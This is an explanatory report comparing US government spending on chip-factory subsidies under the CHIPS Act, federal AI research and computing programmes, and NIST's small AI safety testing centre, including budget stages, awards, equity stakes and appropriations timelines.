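# Public Funding for Chips, AI Research and AI Safety Testing: How Government Budgets Compare

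## What is being compared, and how does public money reach it?

Governments support artificial intelligence (AI) by subsidising the factories that make the chips it runs on, paying for research and the large computers researchers need, and funding offices that write technical standards and test AI systems for danger. The United States has budgeted far more for chip factories than for safety testing. Lawmakers appropriated $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry in August 2022, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023), a guide for members of Congress. For fiscal year (FY) 2026, which runs from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026, they allowed "up to $10,000,000" for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, according to the wording reproduced in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

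The $52.7 billion for chips (the "CHIPS money") covers six fiscal years, FY2022 to FY2027, while CAISI's $10 million covers one. Even as a yearly average, the CHIPS money would not be fully comparable, because $24 billion of it became available in FY2022. The two figures also differ in legal status, since Congress wrote the chip sum into a statute, while CAISI's figure is an upper limit in a document that accompanies a statute.

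### The three kinds of spending

Semiconductor support consists of grants, loans and tax breaks for companies that build chip factories, or "fabs", plus funding for research into how to make chips. Samsung, for example, is building and expanding fabs in Austin and Taylor, Texas, at an estimated cost of $37 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), the Department of Commerce awarded the company about $4.7 billion towards them, or 12.8% of the expected investment. Samsung pays for most of the project, and the subsidy is meant to get it built in Texas rather than somewhere cheaper. Not all of this support can usefully be counted as AI spending, because chips also go into cars, phones and missiles. Congress reserved $2 billion of the CHIPS money for older types of chip, which the Senate Commerce Committee's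 *The CHIPS Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary* calls essential to the car industry and the military.

AI research and computing is a more scattered category, consisting mostly of grants to universities and laboratories, plus publicly funded computers. As a small example, Citizens Against Government Waste's *University of Maryland* lists $1,031,000 for an AI centre at the university among the local projects for FY2026. Congress also provided $30 million that year for the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers they could not afford. Much of the grant money comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF), an independent federal agency. In FY2024, the NSF was the largest federal funder of university research in computer and information science, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science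 Committee briefing for a hearing on the science budget.

Safety infrastructure means publicly funded standards, measurement methods, testing bodies and safety research for AI. Its typical product is an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it fails and whether its safeguards work. To test a model's hacking ability, for instance, evaluators can place it in a simulated company network, tell it to break into a protected machine, and record how far it gets and how much help it had. The costs are mainly skilled staff and computing time, and no building on the scale of a fab is needed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the testing centre's official page, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main risks its evaluations cover. The page also reports a completed assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the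 Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

Standards work is slower. The centre has published a draft guide to evaluating "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, and NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027. A guide like this lets two laboratories testing the same model produce comparable results.

These categories overlap. A university grant for research into making models more reliable could count as AI research or as safety infrastructure, and an evaluation of a foreign model can serve commercial rivalry as much as safety. The Maryland grant came from the same budget account that funds CAISI.

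### NIST and CAISI

That account belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST keeps the country's official measurement standards and develops the calibration and testing methods that manufacturers, laboratories and public-safety bodies rely on. It does not regulate industry. Its budget for FY2026 was about $1.85 billion. NIST also set up the office that handed out the chip subsidies, so one agency has been involved in both the largest and the smallest sums in this comparison.

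CAISI is a small centre inside NIST that has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) presented the change to its advisers as a transformation of the old institute. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the order's uneven effects. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The budget documents for FY2026 and FY2027 use the second name, and the rest of this report calls the centre "CAISI" whatever the date.

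CAISI tests AI developers' models under voluntary agreements and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also examines foreign systems for hidden weaknesses and works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security on evaluation methods. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this voluntary arrangement with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national standards.

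### From authorization to payment

Federal money passes through four stages, and the figure in a headline can come from any of them. The chip programme went through all four slowly enough that the differences between them are visible.

An authorization is a law that creates a programme or sets a spending target for it without providing money. Congress authorized aid for chip factories in a defence act that became law on 1 January 2021. For the next nineteen months, the Commerce Department had permission to run the programme but no money for it.

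An appropriation supplies budget authority, which is permission to make commitments that the Treasury must honour. For chips, this came with the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2022.

An obligation is a binding commitment to spend. The Commerce Department opened applications in February 2023 and signed its first preliminary memorandum with a company that December, but these memoranda guarantee nothing. It made its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the appropriation. By the end of January 2025 the department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion for 40 projects. Another 12 companies held preliminary agreements, and as of June 2026 public records did not show whether any had received a final award.

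An outlay is the payment itself. Under a typical chip award, the department reimburses a company as it completes agreed milestones. The companies' expected completion dates range from November 2024 to October 2033, so some of the money Congress appropriated in 2022 may leave the Treasury more than a decade later.

Confusing the stages produces some very large errors. When the CHIPS and Science Act passed, several press reports put its cost at close to $300 billion. Federal Budget IQ pointed out that this figure included billions in authorizations for scientific research, which would need separate appropriations in later years. Official summaries also use a total of $54.2 billion, which is the CHIPS money plus $1.5 billion for wireless technology, all of it appropriated.

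### Money that needs a yearly vote, and money that does not

Discretionary spending is money that Congress decides each year in appropriations bills. Mandatory spending, such as Social Security pensions, is paid automatically under a standing law. CAISI is funded entirely by discretionary spending. The chip programme is harder to classify. Congress appropriated the CHIPS money in a single emergency law that fixed the amounts for years ahead, so the programme's managers have not needed a new vote for each instalment. For this reason, the House Science Committee's briefing classes NSF's small share of the CHIPS money as mandatory and leaves it out of the agency's ordinary budget tables.

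A tax expenditure is revenue that a government gives up through a credit or exemption. Companies that build chip factories can claim a credit worth 35% of what they invest, up from 25% before the law changed in 2025. A company that puts $1 billion into qualifying buildings and equipment takes $350 million off its tax bill. If it owes less than that, it can treat the credit as tax already paid and collect the difference.

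The credit is on top of the $52.7 billion and does not go through an appropriations bill, so totals of appropriations leave it out. Its cost is not fixed because it depends on how much companies decide to build, and they must start construction by the end of 2026. When the law passed, Federal Budget IQ put the cost at $24.3 billion over five years, at the old rate.

### Ceilings, explanatory statements and stopgaps

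Congress divides the discretionary budget into twelve bills a year. In each chamber, the Appropriations Committee splits the total among twelve subcommittees, and each subcommittee must keep its bill within its own ceiling. NIST falls under the subcommittee for Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies. The ceiling for that bill in FY2026 was $78.011 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*. CAISI's $10 million is about 0.013% of that.

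In the same bill, the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) lists $37.1 billion for the Justice Department, including the FBI and the federal prisons, and $33.2 billion for the science agencies, nearly all of it for NASA and NSF. The Commerce Department's $11.1 billion covers the census and the weather service as well as NIST. (These parts add up to more than the ceiling because the Research Service leaves out certain offsets, such as cancelled balances from earlier years.) Once the subcommittee reaches its ceiling, it can give CAISI more only by giving something else in the bill less. For FY2027 the House committee lowered the ceiling by $670 million, to $77.341 billion. The CHIPS money did not face this competition because emergency appropriations don't count toward the ceilings.

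The explanatory statement that accompanies the bill sets out how much appropriators want spent on particular activities. CAISI's figure appears there, not in the law. The FY2026 act, reproduced in the Congressional Record (2026), gives NIST's main research account $1,249,239,000 but does not mention CAISI. The statement directs "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to $10,000,000" to work through CAISI. The first figure is a minimum but the second is a maximum, so NIST could spend far less than $10 million on CAISI and still comply with the statement.

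Agencies normally follow explanatory statements closely, if only because the same appropriators will write next year's bill. But earmarks, formally called congressionally directed spending, fund named local projects and have much firmer protection. The statute itself reserves $405,331,366 of the same NIST account, almost a third of it, for a list of these projects and bars NIST from moving the money to any other purpose. The law therefore protects the University of Maryland's $1,031,000 more strongly than it protects any money for CAISI.

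Congress rarely finishes all this by 1 October. When it is late, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, usually at the previous year's funding level. Without one, agencies that depend on the unfinished bills shut down. FY2026 began with a 43-day shutdown, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026), and continued under a stopgap. President Trump signed the bill that covers NIST on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year.

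In FY2024 Congress cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10% and set the $10 million limit for the AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. For FY2025 it passed a full-year continuing resolution, a stopgap that carries over the previous year's funding. Public Knowledge (2025), an advocacy group that was lobbying for more NIST funding, complained that this extended the cut for a second year.

FY2027 has started in the same way. The House cleared a continuing resolution on 1 September 2026, well before the fiscal year began (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). It runs out on 11 December. At the end of November the twelve bills were still unfinished, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, described another stopgap, lasting until February or March, as the most likely outcome. Such a law can include "anomalies", exceptions that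 fund a named activity above its old level, and the White House has asked for several, including money for missile defence and for fighting wildfires. An activity without an exception has to wait for the full-year bill to get an increase, even if the president has requested one, as the FY2027 budget request does for CAISI.

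## How much public money goes to chips in the United States?

The chip programme has avoided these yearly delays because the 2022 law fixed its funding in advance. The Commerce Department received $50 billion of the $52.7 billion: $39 billion to subsidise factories and $11 billion for research and development (R&D). Of the rest, the Defense Department received $2 billion for a network of university-based centres that turn laboratory designs into prototypes. The State Department received $500 million to work with allied governments on secure telecommunications and chip supply, and NSF received $200 million to train workers. The table shows each year's amounts in millions of dollars, using the breakdown by Sargent and colleagues.

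| Purpose | FY2022 | FY2023 | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory incentives | 19,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 39,000 |
| R&D | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,300 | 1,100 | 1,600 | 0 | 11,000 |
| Defence | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| International | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Workforce | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
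| Total | 24,000 | 7,525 | 6,825 | 6,650 | 7,150 | 550 | 52,700 |

The last instalment of the factory money became available in FY2026, but the department can keep spending the money until it runs out. In 2024 Congress moved $3.5 billion of it to Secure Enclave, a programme to give the military and intelligence agencies a protected supply of advanced chips, leaving $35.5 billion for commercial factories. The department may use up to $6 billion of the factory money to back loans, which could total as much as $75 billion. The loans can exceed the $6 billion because the budget records only what the government expects a loan to cost it, rather than the full amount lent.

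### How a company gets an award

The grants and the tax credit are meant to offset the higher cost of making chips in the United States. For the most advanced chips, the difference is up to 40%, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024).

A company applies with a plan for a particular site. Officials give most weight to the project's value for economic and national security, but they also consider its commercial prospects, finances, technical readiness and workforce plans. If they think an award is likely, the department signs a preliminary memorandum, checks the proposal in detail and negotiates final terms. For an award above $3 billion, the president must also certify to Congress that the larger sum is necessary.

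To set the size of a subsidy, officials compare it with the project's total cost, estimate the company's profits and account for the tax credit the company expects to claim. Companies have a reason to understate their profits, because a less profitable project seems to need a larger subsidy. For 27 of the first 40 projects, the department therefore negotiated agreements that give the government a share of any profits above a set threshold. The department wanted to encourage honest forecasts and didn't expect to collect much money, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explains in *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026).

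The final agreement divides the project into milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. Each milestone normally has an anticipated date and a later due date. A company that misses the anticipated date loses nothing, but if it misses the due date, it forfeits the payment for that milestone. If the company hasn't finished the whole project by the "clawback" date, the department can demand back money it has already paid.

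### Awards and payments so far

Four companies account for about 84% of the money the department awarded to its first 19 recipients. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, has up to $11.6 billion, including loans, for its factories in Arizona. Intel has $7.9 billion, Micron $6.4 billion and Samsung $4.7 billion.

By mid-July 2026 the department had awarded $31.7 billion in direct funding, 89% of the $35.5 billion available, to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to GAO. Three companies also had loans totaling $6.8 billion. In June, the Congressional Research Service listed twelve companies that had preliminary agreements but no final awards. Two of them, Bosch and Powerex, had final awards by mid-July. The largest remaining preliminary agreement is with Wolfspeed, for up to $750 million. The Research Service found no factory award that the department had publicly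 cancelled or reduced.

By April 2026 the department had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42% of the direct funding it had awarded. But $7.9 billion of this went to Intel under special terms that the company negotiated in 2025. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion of the $23.3 billion they had been awarded, or 22%.

### How much of it is for AI?

The Research Service sorts the first $30.7 billion of awards by type of chip, not by use, so AI's share can only be a rough estimate. Logic chips do calculations and memory chips store data. "Leading-edge" chips have the smallest and most densely packed circuits. The company figures below include loans.

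| Product | Share of funding | Largest awards | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | 59% | TSMC $11.6bn, Intel $7.9bn, Samsung $4.7bn | AI processors, phones, laptops, servers |
| Leading-edge memory | 20% | Micron $6.4bn | AI servers, other computers, phones |
| Current-generation and mature chips | 10% | Texas Instruments $1.6bn, GlobalFoundries $1.6bn | Cars, industrial equipment, weapons |
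| Packaging, materials and other | About 11% | SK hynix $1.0bn, Amkor $0.4bn, GlobalWafers $0.4bn | All kinds of chip, including AI chips |

If every leading-edge factory counted as an AI factory, AI's share of these awards would be 79%, or about $24 billion, which is less than half of the CHIPS money. That is an overestimate, because the same factories also make chips for phones and ordinary computers.

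AI has nevertheless become a bigger part of these factories' purpose. TSMC reportedly brought forward mass production at its second Arizona factory from 2028 to 2027, and an executive gave "AI-related demand from our customers" as the reason. Intel agreed in September 2025 to make products that work with Nvidia's AI systems.

The department's newest factory awards, added between August 2025 and July 2026, provide $765 million in direct funding to nine projects, none of which makes leading-edge logic or memory. USA Rare Earth received $277 million, plus a $1.3 billion loan, for mining, metals and magnets. Bosch received $225 million to make chips that control electric power, and Crucible Metals received $210 million for a refinery in Tennessee.

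### The tax credit

Companies claim the tax credit on what they build, without competing for it or negotiating milestones. The Treasury can reclaim an overpayment and usually adds a 20% penalty, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 26, Internal Revenue Code*.

For a large project, the tax credit can easily be worth more than the grant. Samsung's grant is $4.7 billion. If all of its planned $37 billion investment in Texas qualified, the credit would be worth $9.3 billion at the original 25% rate and $13 billion at the 35% rate, which applies to property that enters service after 2025. While Congress was considering the increase, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that supports the subsidies, called the credit "even more important" than the grants and loans and asked Congress to extend it to chip design (*US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits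 Must Be Extended and Broadened*, 2025).

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, originally estimated the lost revenue at $24.3 billion through FY2031. CRFB's *CBO Estimates "Chips-Plus" Bill Would Cost $79 billion* includes a table showing that CBO (2022) expected $22.1 billion of this by the end of FY2026. When Congress raised the rate in 2025, the official estimate for the increase alone was $14.9 billion through FY2034. The cost continues for years after the deadline of 31 December 2026 because a company only has to start construction by then.

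The two estimates add up to about $39 billion, more than all the direct funding awarded so far. The total is rough because the estimates are three years apart and the first wasn't revised when the second was made. If companies now plan to build more than the estimators assumed in 2022, the original 25% will also cost more than expected.

More recent figures cover only part of the cost. The Treasury's cash payments to companies whose credit exceeds their tax bill were $2.2 billion in FY2025, and the Treasury Department's *Mandatory Funding Levels FY 2027* forecasts $3.7 billion for FY2026 and $4.7 billion for FY2027. That makes $10.6 billion over three years, not counting the tax that the credit saves profitable companies, which the Treasury reports separately. Even a full figure would not show how much the government could save by repealing the credit, because companies would probably build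 less without it. The Treasury Department's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027* gives this warning about tax breaks in general.

### From grants to shares

In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's subsidy into an investment. The government agreed to release $8.9 billion in exchange for 9.9% of the company's shares. The unpaid part of Intel's factory award made up $5.7 billion of that money, and the other $3.2 billion came from the Secure Enclave program. The government can also buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. Intel's chief financial officer said the arrangement was meant to discourage the company from selling that business.

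On 15 July 2026 the stake was worth $44.6 billion, according to GAO, a gain on paper of almost $36 billion. That is more than the department has awarded in direct funding to all companies combined. But the gain came during a boom, with worldwide chip sales in March 2026 79% higher than a year earlier, and the government has to sell the shares to turn the gain into money. Intel has also warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could undo the deal.

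In exchange for the shares, the department gave up most of its control over what Intel would build with the subsidy. It removed Intel's remaining milestones and agreed to treat all six projects as complete once Intel had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so the projects counted as complete on the day the parties amended the agreement. One of Intel's planned factories, in New Albany, Ohio, had slipped from 2026 to 2030, and a month before the deal Intel had said it might cancel the plant if it couldn't find more customers. Work there was continuing in June 2026, but the department no longer requires Intel to report progress on the old milestones, and taxpayers could make a large profit on the shares even if the factory never opens.

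Later deals included equity from the start. USA Rare Earth gave the government shares worth $277 million for its $277 million grant, plus warrants (rights to buy more shares at a set price) worth about $302 million for its loan. Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker, and affiliates of Crucible Metals also gave equity for their awards.

### What happened to the research money

The government has since taken most of its new stakes using the $11 billion that Congress appropriated for R&D. Much of that money was originally meant for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities would share expensive equipment and develop prototypes. The 2021 defence law that authorized the chip programme called for the centre, and the Biden administration awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a non-profit, to run it. Natcast signed up 200 members, chose sites and committed $825 million to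 a facility in New York for research on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits.

In August 2025 the Commerce Department cancelled the award. After consulting the Justice Department, it had concluded that the creation of Natcast violated federal law, which made the agreement void. Natcast laid off its entire staff and closed in September. The department recovered most of the money it had paid, but $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for costs such as leases. GAO estimated that at least two years of planning were also lost because of the change of course.

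The department also cancelled a $285 million award for an institute that would have built virtual models of chip production lines, and one of three $100 million awards for advanced packaging, which means connecting several chips so that they work together. The other two packaging awards were still in doubt in July 2026. In all, the department cancelled $7.8 billion in awards. NIST continued its own research on measuring and testing chips, which had cost $347 million by December 2025. By mid-July 2026, nearly four years after the law passed, the department had spent $507 million of the $11 billion, or about 5%.

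The department now plans to run the national centre itself. It issued a charter in April 2026, but a month later officials had not yet discussed it with the Defense Department, the Energy Department or NSF, all of which the law requires to take part. The department has offered the research money to individual companies, usually in return for equity. The first three awards went to SandboxAQ ($500 million to find new chip materials with AI), I-Pulse ($250 million for chips that can withstand harsh conditions) and xLight ($150 million for a new light source for lithography).

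More deals followed in the second half of 2026. In July the department signed letters of intent worth $874 million with seven companies working on AI, photonics and advanced computing (Jamison, *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives*, 2026). In September it made final awards of $775 million to five quantum computing projects, again with government stakes (Hsiao, *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*, 2026). GlobalFoundries received $375 million of that and had also signed one of the July letters, although a year earlier it had stressed that the government owned none of its shares. In October, four makers of power semiconductors shared up to $389 million (Evertiq, *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards*, 2026). The latest award gives up to $38 million to Diraq, a quantum computing company (NIST, *Department of Commerce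 Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026).

These final awards come to about $2.1 billion, excluding the July letters. In *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, Cytera (2026) sees a shift from subsidising factories to supporting a broad set of AI computing technologies. That fits SandboxAQ and some of the July letters, but the awards for quantum computers and power chips have little to do with today's AI systems.

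It's also unclear whether all this is what Congress asked for. GAO found that the department had not publicly explained how its first three company awards, or its preliminary quantum deals, fitted the research programmes in the law. Under rules it changed in April 2026, the department can also invest in a company without requiring it to spend the money on a specific research project. Senator Todd Young, a Republican who drafted the foundation of the 2022 law, objected to the Intel deal, saying Congress never intended the government to take large stakes in companies. *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026) reports his objection and the department's defence that the shares improve the return to taxpayers.

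### Have the subsidies worked?

Most of the factories are unfinished, so it's too early to tell how far the programme will raise American chip production. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported in December 2025 that one of the first 40 projects was complete, citing an earlier GAO review. The United States had about 10% of the world's chip manufacturing capacity in 2022, down from 37% in 1990.

The companies are meeting their contracts. By April 2026, companies other than Intel had completed 24 milestones, all before the contractual due dates. Another 125 were in progress, nine of them past their anticipated dates. But due dates can be renegotiated. One company changed the schedule for two projects so that it could add another site that would open sooner, and it now expects to finish those two projects two years later than planned.

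The delays are longer when measured against the companies' first announcements. TSMC's first Arizona factory slipped from 2024 to 2025 because the company couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. Micron moved the opening of its first New York factory from 2028 to late 2030, and the county government blamed shortages of labour and supplies. Samsung and TSMC both delayed plants while they waited for the federal government to settle their awards. A lack of customers held Intel back.

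The labour shortage also makes the promised jobs harder to fill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's lobby group, projected that 67,000, or 58%, of the jobs the industry would create between 2023 and 2030 would go unfilled. That implies about 115,000 new jobs in total. Thirteen of the first 19 companies were awarded a combined $293 million for training and other workforce programmes, but the department had paid out only $11.2 million of that by April 2026.

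The awards limit what the government contributes to a factory that goes over budget, but the tax credit rises with any extra spending that qualifies.

President Trump has been the subsidies' most prominent critic. In March 2025 he told Congress that companies took the money and "don't spend" it, and that tariffs would be a better way to get factories built. He asked Congress to scrap the law and use the remaining money to reduce the debt. His claim that companies don't spend the money doesn't fit how most awards work, since a company normally has to complete a milestone before the Commerce Department pays. Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued more narrowly that the government was paying too much, and suggested "4% or less" of a project's value. Only 2 of the first 40 projects had awards of 5% or less. TSMC and Micron have since gone below 4% because they promised to invest more. Neither took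 less public money, and Micron received another $275 million.

Whether the subsidies were wasteful depends mostly on what the companies would have built without them. Samsung announced its factory in Taylor in November 2021, nine months before the law passed, but that doesn't show it would have built the factory without a subsidy, because companies may already have been counting on one. A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of federal money as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. GlobalFoundries announced a new factory in New York that July, but local media reported that it was holding back its construction plans until the law passed.

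The later expansions by TSMC and Micron are better evidence for the sceptics, because they involved very little extra grant money. They were still subsidised, though, since the tax credit would cover at least a quarter of any additional spending that qualified. In GAO's comparison of the criteria for the department's two funding rounds, only the second round's list included how far a project needed the subsidy to be viable in the United States. That round covers suppliers of materials and equipment. The biggest awards, including those to TSMC, Intel, Micron and Samsung, all came from the first round.

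## How much goes to AI research and computing in the United States?

About twenty federal agencies pay for AI research out of their own budgets, most of which Congress sets each year. There is no equivalent of the CHIPS money for this research. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which coordinates federal computing research, adds up the amounts the agencies report. According to its latest annual report, the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the president requested just over $2.8 billion for AI R&D in FY2026.

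That figure probably understates government spending. It comes from the budget President Trump sent to Congress in May 2025, and Congress rejected some of its largest cuts. The FY2025 estimate of $4.2 billion is a better guide because NITRD based it on money Congress had already appropriated. The table lists the main funders, with amounts in millions of dollars. Columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

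| Funder | FY2024 actual | FY2025 estimate | FY2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 |
| NSF | 825 | 890 | 517 |
| Defense Department | 806 | 855 | 636 |
| Energy Department | 468 | 646 | 531 |
| Others, including NIST | 543 | 536 | 391 |
| Total | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

NITRD explains that these totals combine "core" projects, which are mainly about AI, with the AI-related part of "crosscut" projects, which are mainly about something else. Crosscut spending made up $1.8 billion of the $4.2 billion in FY2025. NIH, a medical research agency, tops the table because it reported $976 million of crosscut spending, more than half of it for managing and analysing large datasets. On core projects alone, NIH would be fourth, behind the Defense Department, NSF and the Energy Department.

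Actual spending in FY2026 was probably closer to the FY2025 level than to the request. Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion, only 3% less than the year before. It also rejected a $1.1 billion cut to the Energy Department's Office of Science, the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. NITRD notes that agencies tend to spend more than they request in high-priority areas such as computing.

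### What the total leaves out

NITRD counts research and development, so its total doesn't cover the cost of buying AI systems or using them in government. NITRD also has no separate figures for the National Security Agency or the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, two intelligence bodies that take part in the programme. The total also appears to leave out the chip programme's $11 billion research fund, since NIST reports no spending on electronics research.

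The total also excludes most spending on the government's large research computers. Agencies reported $1.9 billion in FY2025 for powerful computers and the software that runs on them, but counted only $230 million of it as AI R&D. The Energy Department counted $60 million out of $772 million. This is reasonable, because scientists also use these machines for work that has little to do with AI, such as simulating nuclear reactions. But the machines can train AI models, and including all of this spending would raise the FY2025 total from $4.2 billion to about $5.9 billion.

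### The National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) requested $655.2 million for AI in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). The money would fund research, education and infrastructure, including datasets and test beds. This is less than NSF's FY2025 plan for AI, but AI would be cut much less than most of what the agency funds. The request would cut NSF's total budget by 55%, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion, and about a sixth of the smaller budget would go to AI.

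The overall cut could matter more to researchers than the AI figure. The House Science Committee reports that NSF expects to fund only 7% of proposals under this budget, down from 18%. The request is also 79% below the $18.9 billion that the CHIPS and Science Act authorized for NSF in FY2027 but did not appropriate.

Congress is unlikely to accept the full cut. A House bill would give NSF $7 billion, 20% less than in FY2026, according to the newsletter *Appropriations Update*. But an appropriation doesn't guarantee that grants go out on time. In July 2026, lawmakers asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration was holding up. He said he wasn't aware of the details, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

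NSF also runs the National AI Research Resource, whose pilot received $30 million in FY2026. The task force that designed the resource estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or more than $400 million a year. According to UIDP's *3-Minute Read* (2026), a briefing by Holten Stringer of the lobbying firm Van Scoyoc Associates, the pilot increasingly appears to serve only the Genesis Mission, the administration's main programme for using AI in science.

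A larger computing project is under construction at the University of Texas at Austin. NSF requested $81.5 million for it in FY2027, more than twice what the pilot received in FY2026.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Energy Department leads the mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The department is building a platform that connects federal supercomputers, laboratories, datasets and AI systems. Researchers will use it for projects such as finding treatments for rare childhood cancers, running laboratories where robots carry out experiments, and designing parts for nuclear weapons. Most of this is research that uses AI, rather than research on AI itself.

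In July 2026 the administration announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" to the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives no breakdown or time period, and the commitments include access to datasets and research facilities as well as grants. Several agencies announced their own amounts at about the same time. The table uses figures from UIDP and from the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026).

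| Agency | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Over $1.5bn | $200m in FY2026, $1.3bn in FY2027 |
| NIH | Over $1.2bn | FY2026 and FY2027 |
| NSF | Up to $583m | Not stated |
| Energy Department | Over $250m | Largest award runs for three years |
| NASA | Over $100m | "The next few years" |

These amounts add up to about $3.6 billion, which leaves roughly $1.4 billion unexplained. Some of the difference may be the value assigned to data and facilities. At least $1.3 billion of the total depends on FY2027 appropriations that Congress hasn't passed. NIH's figure covers spending "aligned with" the mission's goals, so it may include research that NIH would have funded anyway.

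Very little of the $5 billion appears to be new money. The executive order committed no funding, as AIP noted at the time. Four months earlier, Congress had provided $265 million for related work in a budget law: $150 million to prepare the Energy Department's scientific data for AI and $115 million for AI in its nuclear weapons agency. The department announced $320 million for AI models, robotics and automated laboratories in December 2025 and invited applications for another $293 million in March 2026, according to GovCon Wire, a trade publication. Lockwood, a commentator on supercomputing, argues that neither announcement was new investment and that the mission redirects the department's existing resources.

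The FY2027 budget request follows the same pattern. It includes $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, but the administration would take that money from the Office of Science. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) shows that total funding for the department's science offices would rise by only $116 million. Biological and environmental research would lose more than half of its budget.

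Both chambers of Congress have rejected the $1.2 billion office. A Senate draft would instead allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work in three existing Energy Department offices, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). For now, the stopgap law keeps the department at FY2026 funding levels.

Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the $5 billion would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. At the same hearing, members cited a *Nature* article alleging that the administration was moving about $1.5 billion of NSF's money to White House priorities, including Genesis. Kratsios referred questions about the allocation to NSF. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to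 it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

If AI makes scientists much more productive, Genesis could produce more science for the same budget by moving funds from ordinary grants to AI tools. But the tools may be less useful if the fields that supply the data and test the results are shrinking. Asad Ramzanali, a science policy official in the Biden White House, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be part of a larger research portfolio and not a substitute for the work of other agencies. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said that for the mission to last, Congress has to appropriate more money for research and write the mission into law.

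The Energy Department announced another $159 million for Genesis projects in October 2026 (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). Companies and other partners have also pledged $2.5 billion, none of which is public spending. Much of this consists of computing time and access to AI models. Google's contribution, for example, is $40 million in AI usage and cloud credits.

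### The Defense Department

The Defense Department reported $855 million of AI R&D in FY2025, including $100 million in one-off supplemental funding. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, accounted for $324 million. The administration's FY2026 proposal for DARPA also put chips ahead of AI, cutting AI research to $242 million while raising electronics research from $731 million to $1 billion.

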